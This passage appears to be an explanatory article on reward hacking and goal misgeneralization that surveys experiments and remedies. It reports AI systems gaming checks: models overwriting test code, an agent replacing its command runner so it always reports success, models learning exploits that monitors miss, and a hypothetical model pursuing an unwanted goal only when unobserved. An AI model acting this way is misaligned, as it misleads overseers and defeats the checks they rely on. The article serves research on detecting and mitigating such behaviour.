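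If the reward rises while the second measure stalls or falls, the fourth step, Ng's comparison, helps to show what needs to change. The reward itself may have to change, as in CoastRunners, or training may also need to make the agent try the intended behaviour, as in the text version of the boat race.

If the two measures rise together, the developers have found no loophole at that level of optimization pressure. They need to repeat the test whenever they train for longer, use a stronger model or give the system new tools.

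## Checking which goal a correctly rewarded system has learned

A reward with no loopholes can still fail to determine which goal a system learns. In the mazes with red doors, seeking doors and seeking red things earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a traveller, Alice. It scores each flight by weighting its price, number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant can learn any weights that reproduce her choices, and it happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. The table shows one of her two recorded choices and an invented new one.

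| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: price 7, non-stop, night (Alice's pick) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: price 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: price 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights fit Alice's choice of flight, but in the new case the assistant books the expensive night flight. Her records contain no mistakes, but they don't include a choice between two non-stop daytime flights at different prices. One such choice would have ruled out the learned weights.

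### A wrong goal or a lost skill

A system that does badly in a new situation may have the wrong goal, or it may no longer know what to do. Shah and colleagues' definition separates these failures. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if prompting or a little fine-tuning quickly gets it to do the task well there, compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the task well without such tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting,

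- the model is capable of the intended task,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They call their account of capability provisional, since "quickly" has no exact meaning.

One of their examples shows both failures in the same agent. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes every time. During training, a partner bot often visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to follow it, although following is never itself rewarded. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could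 observe the penalties.

Langosco and colleagues propose a numerical test for the same distinction, which compares how probable a path would be for an agent heading towards some goal and for a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, one agent went to where the goal used to be, a path about 8 million times more probable for a goal-directed agent than for a fixed rule. Another agent got lost when its starting point moved, and the test gave only a 7% chance that it was pursuing a goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so most experiments rely on watching what an agent does.

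### The coin experiments

The standard demonstration, by Langosco and colleagues, uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but during testing it was in a random place the agent could reach. The trained agent ran skilfully to the end of the test levels and usually ignored the coin.

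An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the raw score is misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that just ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small gap could come from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as their baseline. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so it may have been slightly attracted to coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins.

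"Go right" and "go to the wall" both fit the agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "go right". But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to those values. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different proxies for the intended goal of getting the coin.

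Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so more often reduced it further. But an engineer watching the average reward could easily miss the wrong goal, because so few levels would hardly change that average. Suppose an agent always runs right and hits half of the misplaced coins by accident. It would lose 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points per level, so it would average 9.9 out of 10 if it made no other mistakes.

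In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both choices fit the training data, but the agent's built-in tendencies favoured colour over shape.

### Language models with two goals to choose from

The effect can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" Every example was consistent with always asking a question before answering.

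In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of the coin experiment for language models more recent than Gopher. They turned mathematics word problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The 1,266 training questions came in two versions, one with the correct answers in shuffled positions and one where the correct answer was always option A.

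They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers. After the always-A training, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about what guessing would get. The same model scored 67% after shuffled training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% after shuffled training and 31% after always-A training. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama's failure shows that size alone does not prevent a model from learning to choose A instead.

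Some models could still work out the right answers. In one case, Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated that two juice boxes differed in price by 2 dollars, which was option D, and then chose A. A language model judge found this mismatch in 66% of that model's answers, compared with 6% after training with shuffled answers. A stricter check, which looked for the right final number in the reasoning, found it in only 19%. The exact rate is uncertain, but the model had clearly kept some of the skill. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers nearly eliminated the mismatch in this model. This also fits the definition of capability as something a little tuning can bring out.

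The preference for option A sometimes spread to unrelated questions. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A and never when it was option B, because the model had learned to prefer a position rather than harm. After retraining on shuffled mathematics questions, the model still chose killing 70% of the time when that option came first. The test used a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option, but a model that has recovered on its training task can evidently keep the wrong goal on other tasks.

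Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple account of how training chooses between rival goals. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i produces a share wᵢ of the answers. Each share is proportional to the exponential of a score, and reinforcement learning changes the score at the rate

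wᵢ × (policy i's average reward − the mixture's average reward)

Policies that earn less than the average reward produce a shrinking share of the answers as training continues. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger share gains faster. Suppose a proxy policy starts with 40% of the answers, the intended policy with 20%, and a policy that fails at the task with 40%. The first two earn 1 and the third earns 0. By the time the failing policy's share has dropped to 1%, the proxy policy has 88% and the intended one has 11%, even though both earned the same reward.

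To test the idea, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions correctly when the prompt was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. After this training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

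The researchers planted these policies, so the experiment shows that accurate rewards can select a harmful policy, but not how often this happens. The simple account leaves out that real training also changes the policies.

### Why variety differs from cleanliness

Training data from more situations can help prevent goal misgeneralization, but the amount of data matters less than Bengio and colleagues suggest when they attribute the problem to limited data. The standard agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 levels with varied layouts and hazards, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so none could distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

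*Variety* here means examples in which the rival goals lead to different actions. Clean data can lack it. Every label in the always-A training set was correct, and there was no unwanted content for a filter to remove. A representative sample can lack it too, because if the coin is at the right-hand end of every level that exists today, the sample will contain no cases that separate the goals. The training set with 2% of its coins misplaced had the variety to separate the goals, even though it did not match the test levels, where every coin was in a random place. Cleaning could even do harm if an engineer treated the few levels with misplaced coins as errors and deleted them.

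How much variety a system needs in training is hard to predict. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin at varying positions in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for agents to learn to find it anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the reward's position within one corner of a maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the reward could appear was quite large.

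Longer training episodes can also add variety. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In longer games, they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw the monsters disappear and learned to switch to apples.

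Developers can vary only the features they think of, whether in training or in testing. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. An assistant that booked restaurant tables before Covid-19 might have learned to arrange meetings in restaurants, when the intended goal was to arrange them wherever the user prefers. Twenty yes-or-no features that never change in training allow more than a million new combinations. Testing each feature separately takes only twenty changes, but it can miss a goal that depends on two features together.

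The date is one feature that developers cannot fully vary in training, because no training set contains tasks from the future. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose policies depended on whether a task came from 2024, 2025, 2026 or 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved its work on those tasks but left it underperforming on later ones, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its work on 2027 tasks. Developers who refreshed the data every year would therefore fix only the previous year's failure each time.

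### What reward does to the learner

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against assuming that a well-trained system seeks reward just because reinforcement learning raises reward. The argument covers policy-gradient methods, which most developers use for reinforcement learning on language models.

These methods make actions that earned reward more likely in similar situations by strengthening the computations that produced them. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it, none of which involve the button. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no habit of acting to get reward. It may even avoid pressing the button, because that would retrain it to pursue button presses instead of binning rubbish. The perfect-labels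 experiment on test gaming, from a paper Turner co-wrote, fits this view, since approved answers there seemed to reinforce reasoning that nobody had meant to reward.

One objection is that training selects systems that earn a lot of reward, and a system that seeks reward should earn the most. Turner replies that the same process selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people care more directly about food, friends and love.

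Another objection is that certain algorithms provably find the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner answers that these proofs assume an agent explores far more than any real one could. Without that exploration, an agent may not learn to seek the highest reward, just as a person who has never tried a drug does not crave it, however rewarding it would be.

The scope of the argument is also disputed. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post asking for proofs or experiments, cites the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of algorithms do make reward the target. The case is clearest for a system that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward, because it runs that search every time it acts. Turner's essay does not rule this out. Some of the disagreement is about wording, because a training algorithm can maximise reward without the trained policy seeking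 it.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already produces thoughts such as "this will score well", reinforcement learning can strengthen them. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce it.

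Bengio and colleagues argue that the best strategy for a system that seeks reward is to give itself the reward and stop people from interfering. They compare an AI system to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish, but can take the fish once it is strong enough. Likewise, a capable system might learn that every past success ended with a high number in a computer's memory, and that it could write the number there itself.

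That argument assumes the system already seeks reward, which Turner doubts. The goals "put rubbish in the bin" and "make the number in memory high" agree on every training example in which nobody can reach the memory, so the dispute is about which of the two a system will learn. A proof about the best way to maximise reward cannot settle this, and experiments have not settled it so far. Both sides cite a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model occasionally altered its own reward code. Bengio and colleagues stress that the model did this at all, while Turner stresses how rarely it did.

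### A test with rewards for cheating

An experiment from July 2026 examined what models learn when cheating is rewarded. It used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding tasks with checks that the models could cheat. Although the reward was flawed, it still left several possible goals open: the models could learn a collection of tricks, a general drive for reward, or a broadly malicious character.

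Both learned to cheat, and their cheating increased on new tasks too. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment with tests that were hard to fool, it replaced the program that ran commands with one that always reported success.

This habit carried over only partly to other situations. In unfamiliar settings the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task they usually didn't look for the reward code, though they found and exploited it the few times they did. Six tests for behaviour such as sabotage and helping malicious users showed essentially no increase in misconduct. The researchers also added a prompt that condemned cheating, to see whether disobeying it would teach the models to misbehave more widely. The models soon went back to cheating, but the results of the wider tests barely changed.

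The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and some inclination to use them. A general drive for reward should have produced more even gains across tasks with a score to exploit. Still, nearly all the tasks involved software, and the researchers say their training may have been too weak to produce a broader change. Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production coding tasks did find broad misalignment, but its model had first been trained on documents about the hacks. Kimi and GPT-OSS also became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour.

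### Building situations that separate the goals

To find out which goal a system has learned, developers have to put it in situations where the rival goals would lead to different actions. They can list whatever always accompanied reward in training, such as a position, a colour, a helpful partner or a phrase in the prompt, and then change one of these while keeping the rest the same. The test of Qwen2.5 1.5B did this by swapping the two career options. The test with the passable wall distinguished between two proxies that would lead to the same behaviour when only the coin was moved.

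Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests a similar test, in which a system chooses between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. A system that reliably takes the reward meets this definition. The test has to separate the reward from the task, because a model that finds an unintended way to pass a check may be trying to complete the task as it understands it.

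A low score in these situations is not enough to show that a system has learned the wrong goal, so developers should also measure how well it achieves each rival goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this check for agents in "distinguishing levels", where the true goal and a proxy require different behavior. In one game, agents earn reward for opening chests and need keys to do it, but no distinguishing level has more than three chests within reach. An agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake, since an agent that had lost its skills would collect few keys and open few chests.

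For the coin game, the possible results look like this:

| Behaviour when the coin moves | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent dies or gets stuck | Lost skill |
| It reaches the end and gets the coin about as often as an agent that cannot see it | Wrong goal, such as "go right" |
| It gets the coin far more often than that | It is not simply going right |

The last result is a pass, but it rules out only "go right" and similar goals. The agent might be looking for anything yellow, and moving the coin would never reveal that. When a model chose the harmful career in none of 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval still included true rates of up to 7%.

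A test can fail to reveal a system's goal if the system can recognise the test. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an unwanted goal and knows its developers would shut it down for acting on it. The model acts on that goal only when it believes nobody is watching, and otherwise behaves exactly as a model with the intended goal would.

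## Changing the objective and testing the change

After developers find the cause of a system's misbehaviour, they must choose a remedy that addresses it. If the system has learned the wrong goal, they need to train it in more varied situations. The table lists remedies for other faults.

| Fault | Remedy | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A known loophole | Close it or penalise its use | Other loopholes remain |
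| Errors that differ between reward models | Combine several models | The models share an error |
| A reward written without some situations in mind | Treat the reward as evidence about the intended goal | The system also avoids good surprises |
| Over-optimisation | Penalise distance from a reference policy, or stop early | Some exploits cost little distance or appear early |
| Habits that training teaches besides the reward | Change the prompt used in training | The habits return under other prompts |

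### Closing loopholes and adding penalties

The most direct remedy for a known loophole is to close it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that earned rewards by finding the fix in a project's version history or copying the required function from another folder. The developers deleted these copies. They also restored the original test files before scoring, so agents could not raise their scores by editing the tests.

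A score can fall sharply once a loophole is removed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents found saved files containing the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases. In a clean environment without those files, the score was 68.1%. That environment also lacked the agents' tools, so the missing files may not explain the whole drop.

When developers can detect an exploit but cannot remove it, they can subtract a penalty. The penalty has to be large enough to make the exploit a bad bet. In the coding benchmark where a Qwen model could overwrite run_tests(), an answer earns 0.5 for its format and 3 for passing the tests. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of exploits, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and subtracts P from each flagged attempt. If the model honestly solves a share s of the problems, the average rewards are

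exploit: 3.5 − 0.9P
honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 0.1P

When P is 3, the average reward is 0.8 for the exploit and 0.2 + 3s for an honest attempt, where s is the share of problems the model solves. The exploit's reward is therefore higher whenever the model solves less than 20% of the problems. When P is 4, the averages are −0.1 and 0.1 + 3s, so the reward for honest attempts is always higher.

Easier problems raise s, and they can reduce hacking even without a monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on problem sets of different difficulty. Without a monitor, all runs learned to hack when the model initially solved the problems 20% of the time, compared with 60% of runs when it initially solved them 49% of the time. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that easier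 problems prevented hacking in Phi-4-mini but not in Llama-3.2-3B. Changing the training data to easier tasks can therefore reduce gaming, but it leaves the loophole open.

Penalties can also move a model from one exploit to another. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B an arithmetic task with three kinds of exploit and a monitor that detected only one. With a penalty, the model stopped using the detectable exploit but used another on about 26% of attempts, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the hacking had stopped.

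Developers using learned rewards can combine several reward models and take the lowest score. Suppose three models give a gamed answer 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and a good answer 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The first model alone would favour the gamed answer, but the lowest scores favour the good one, 0.6 to 0.2. If all three models gave the gamed answer 0.9, combining them would not help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two 2024 papers on combining reward models this way. According to their titles, such groups "help mitigate overoptimization" but "do not eliminate reward hacking".

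### Treating the written reward as evidence

Developers can close or penalise only the loopholes they know about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to handle situations the designers never considered. The system treats the written reward as evidence about the intended goal, given the environment the designers had in mind when they wrote it.

The method describes a reward by a list of weights, one for each feature of the system's behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the designers wrote, M̃ the training environment, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces there. If the true weights are w, that behaviour is worth w·φ̃, the sum of each weight times its feature. The assumption is

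P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

In words, designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by their true goal. The number β measures how skilled they are at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward, and Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designers could have written.

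Suppose a robot's designers choose between two rewards, one that keeps it on dirt paths and one that sends it across grass. If they want to protect the grass, the resulting behaviours are worth 3 and 1, respectively. If they prefer the robot on the grass, the values are 1 and 3. With β = 1, designers who want to protect the grass would choose the dirt-path reward with probability e³/(e³ + e) ≈ 88%, while designers who prefer the robot on the grass would choose it with probability 12%. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the dirt-path reward makes it 88% likely that the designers want to protect the grass.

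Now suppose the robot meets lava. The training environment contained none, so the written reward is equally consistent with every possible weight for lava. The robot can reach a target worth 10 in four steps by crossing the lava, or in eight steps by going around it. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward.

| Route | Value if lava is harmless | Value if lava costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 6 | −14 |
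| Around it | 2 | 2 |

If a robot's reward has no penalty for lava and the robot takes that reward literally, it crosses the lava. Even if the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that lava is harmful, crossing is still better on average (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 14 = 4). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which is to go around the lava.

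In simulations, the method reliably kept the robot off the lava when the robot could identify terrain directly. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because uncertainty about the reward was harder to work out from terrain that the classifier had already labelled. The method also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. It requires a lot of computation, and the true goal has to be among the goals it considers.

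*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, likewise assumes that the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment. This assumption also fails when that environment already contains the loophole. In CoastRunners, the lagoon was part of the game the agent trained on, so this method would treat going in circles as evidence of what the designers wanted.

### Limiting optimisation

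With the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, such as the starting model, training maximises

average reward − λ × K

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives an answer once in a million times, always giving that answer produces a K of log(1,000,000), or 13.8. With λ = 0.1 this costs 1.38, so the model would need a large gain in reward to make the change worthwhile.

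The penalty can fail when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular worthless answer once in a trillion answers, but the reward model scores it at one million. A model that gives this answer 0.1% of the time gains 1,000 in average reward, while K is only about 0.02. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies this problem and notes that an upper limit on the reward prevents it. If no answer could score above 1, this one could add at most 0.001 to the average.

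An upper limit on reward does not prevent ordinary exploits. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the coding reward could not exceed 3.5 and training penalized moving away from a reference policy, but the model still learned to hack in every unmonitored run on the hard problems.

Stopping training early, near the peak of the true reward, is another way to limit optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Their remedy allows longer training. A language model periodically reviews the outputs and writes new penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, and a judge applies the penalties to every output. This gave better final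 results than training on the reward model alone.

Stopping training early gives up whatever the model would have learned later. It also cannot help much when a model finds an exploit before it has learned anything useful.

### Changing the prompt during training

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training that an exploit is permitted, or even ask for it, then remove the instruction when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses fine-tuning prompts with instructions to write code that works only on the supplied test cases.

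The fine-tuning loss may explain why this can work. Suppose a model would write an exploit 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time when asked for it. Training on that exploit gives a loss of −log(0.05) = 3.0 with the ordinary prompt and −log(0.8) = 0.22 with the request. Because the model already tends to write the exploit when asked, training with the request has less to change in how the model acts without it. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts work better as inoculation if they draw out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training.

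In *recontextualization*, which Azarbal and other researchers proposed in 2025, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and developers then train it on those answers under a prompt that tolerates misbehaviour. The first prompt should reduce the number of answers that contain exploits, and training under the second associates any remaining exploits with permission to misbehave. The perfect-labels experiment did roughly the reverse. The model wrote its answers under a prompt that encouraged gaming and was trained on them without that prompt, and gaming increased. A possible drawback of recontextualization is that many reinforcement learning methods assume the answers represent what the model would do under the training prompt, and here they no longer do.

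Inoculated behaviour can return in use if the training instruction or a close paraphrase is restored, according to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that called the model malicious. The resulting models misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a benign one. Those prompts did not cause misbehaviour in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

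*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. One model inoculated this way and then fine-tuned on risky advice misbehaved in 21% of tests similar to that fine-tuning, compared with 49% for a model without inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on these tests and about as well on less similar ones.

### The Qwen3-4B benchmark

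The overwrite-the-tests benchmark allows a direct comparison of several remedies. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems, then measured hacking on 113 other problems with the loophole open, and task performance with it closed. After training without a loophole, the model hacked about 0% of the time. After training with the loophole and no safeguard, it hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem but also tried to overwrite the tests.

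The first version of the benchmark, from December 2025, ran each remedy three times. Screening, as before, leaves flagged attempts out of training.

| Remedy | Hacking | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% | Above training without the loophole |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% | Above training without the loophole |
| 90% accurate monitor, penalty | 15% on average; one run learned to hack | Lower accuracy generally meant lower performance |
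| Probe of internal activity, penalty | 0% | Better than with the judge |
| Probe, screening | One run learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Language model judge, penalty | No run above 20% | Well below the probe and the perfect monitor |
| Language model judge, screening | Two runs learned to hack | Well below the probe and the perfect monitor |
| Inoculation prompting | Varied from low to almost complete | Fell most with the most protective prompt |

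Even perfect screening let a little hacking through. It removed attempts that passed only by overwriting the tests but kept those that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem, so overwriting could still become more common.

The results were less encouraging when Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, with 400 training steps instead of 200. Most runs still learned to hack with a standard penalty from a probe or a judge. With the judge, final performance was slightly above the untrained model's but far below that of a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it was slightly below the untrained model's.

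The probe's results may have changed partly because its training data did. The first probe was trained on examples of test overwriting, and the later one on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own runs, it suppressed hacking again. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy also did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate, because the simulated monitors' errors were random and the model could not learn to exploit them. Models trained against real monitors learned to write exploits that those monitors missed.

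More capable judges worked better, although all the judges had been about equally accurate before training. The model solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

A second task tested whether better monitoring could reduce sycophancy. The model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Combining a stronger judge, easier questions and a lower threshold for flagging answers cut sycophancy by 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, without reducing performance. Wong and colleagues still do not consider monitoring a substitute for carefully designing the reward and the environment.

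### Other models and remedies

Wu and Tang gave four models a similar loophole. Their remedy was to measure how strongly a model's internal activity points in a direction associated with taking shortcuts, then reduce the reward for attempts that scored above average on this measure. The figures below come from the stronger of two versions of the remedy.

| Model | Training | Hack rate (%) | Problems solved with the loophole closed (%) |
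|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No loophole | 2.5 | 15.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, no remedy | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, judge penalty | 31.6 | 8.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, reduced reward | 24.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Loophole, no remedy | 79.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Loophole, reduced reward | 18.1 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Loophole, no remedy | 75.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Loophole, reduced reward | 16.0 | 24.5 |

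The larger Qwen model hacked almost as often as the smaller one. The remedy helped both, but not enough to fix a model that still exploits the tests on one problem in six.

Ward and colleagues use the monitor without changing the reward. They add two groups of neurons to the model and let flagged attempts update only one group, which they delete after training. In Qwen3-8B, this nearly eliminated all kinds of hacking, and the share of problems the model solved rose by about 16 percentage points from before training. Inoculation prompting resulted in more hacking and lower task performance than this method. They also tested a version of their method on Qwen3-32B, but used fine-tuning on recorded coding sessions, so that test does not show how well the method works in reinforcement learning at that size.

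Fixing the training data worked best in one comparison. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, then trained them with reinforcement learning on a task where the models could edit the tests. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of the solutions. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the editable tests, so this filter could not remove the cheating.

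Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to hack without examples of cheating solutions, but with them it hacked in 96% of the final tests. Penalties, inoculation and instructions not to alter the tests each reduced hacking to below 20%. The strictest instruction also reduced honest success to zero. Inoculation lowered honest success early in training, but it later partly recovered. Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero and led to the highest rate of honest success, about 78%.

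That filter worked because the bad examples had taught the model to exploit the tests. The loophole was still there, and two of the eight models in the study found it without any examples.

### Checking the change

These results suggest five steps for testing a remedy:

1. Choose the measure of success, and the result that would count as success, before making the change.
2. Keep that measure out of training.
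3. Compare the changed system with one trained without the loophole, using several runs of each.
4. Test both systems in situations that differ from training.
5. Repeat the tests after further training.

Three runs were too few to show how unreliable the monitors in the Qwen benchmark were. Tests in new situations should include cases where rival goals would lead to different behavior, and other prompts, especially if developers used inoculation. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% after. A penalty during training reduced this to 15%, so its effect only partly carried over to the new problems.

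Further training can also bring a fault back. Khalifa and colleagues' models hardly hacked just after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples, but several began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Testing the models only before reinforcement learning would have missed the problem.

Suppose a publisher trains its news panel with a reward of 1 for each click. To discourage misleading headlines, the publisher adds a penalty of 0.5 each time the panel shows a headline that a filter flags as misleading. Before making the change, it decides to keep the penalty only if readers' scores on a news quiz, which plays no part in training, rise by at least 3 points and stay there. The publisher quizzes 2,000 readers of each version, so a difference of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. For comparison, it also trains a panel on stories whose headlines editors have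 checked by hand.

| Panel | Clicks per 100 visits | Flagged headlines per 100 visits | New reward | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 8 | 10 | 3 | 42 |
| With penalty, after one week | 7.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 46 |
| With penalty, after four weeks | 9 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| With penalty, election week | 10 | 0 | 10 | 33 |
| Headlines checked by editors | 6 | 0 | 6 | 55 |

After one week, the change seems to have worked. By the fourth week, the reward has tripled from its original level, but the quiz score is 6 points lower than before the change and falls further during the election. The panel has learned to choose misleading headlines that the filter does not flag. The publisher rejects the change.

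The comparison panel also helps the publisher decide what to try next. Its page informs readers far better than the misleading page, but it earns a reward of 6 and the misleading page earns 9. By Ng's comparison, the reward is at fault, so training the panel for longer or collecting more clicks would not fix the problem.
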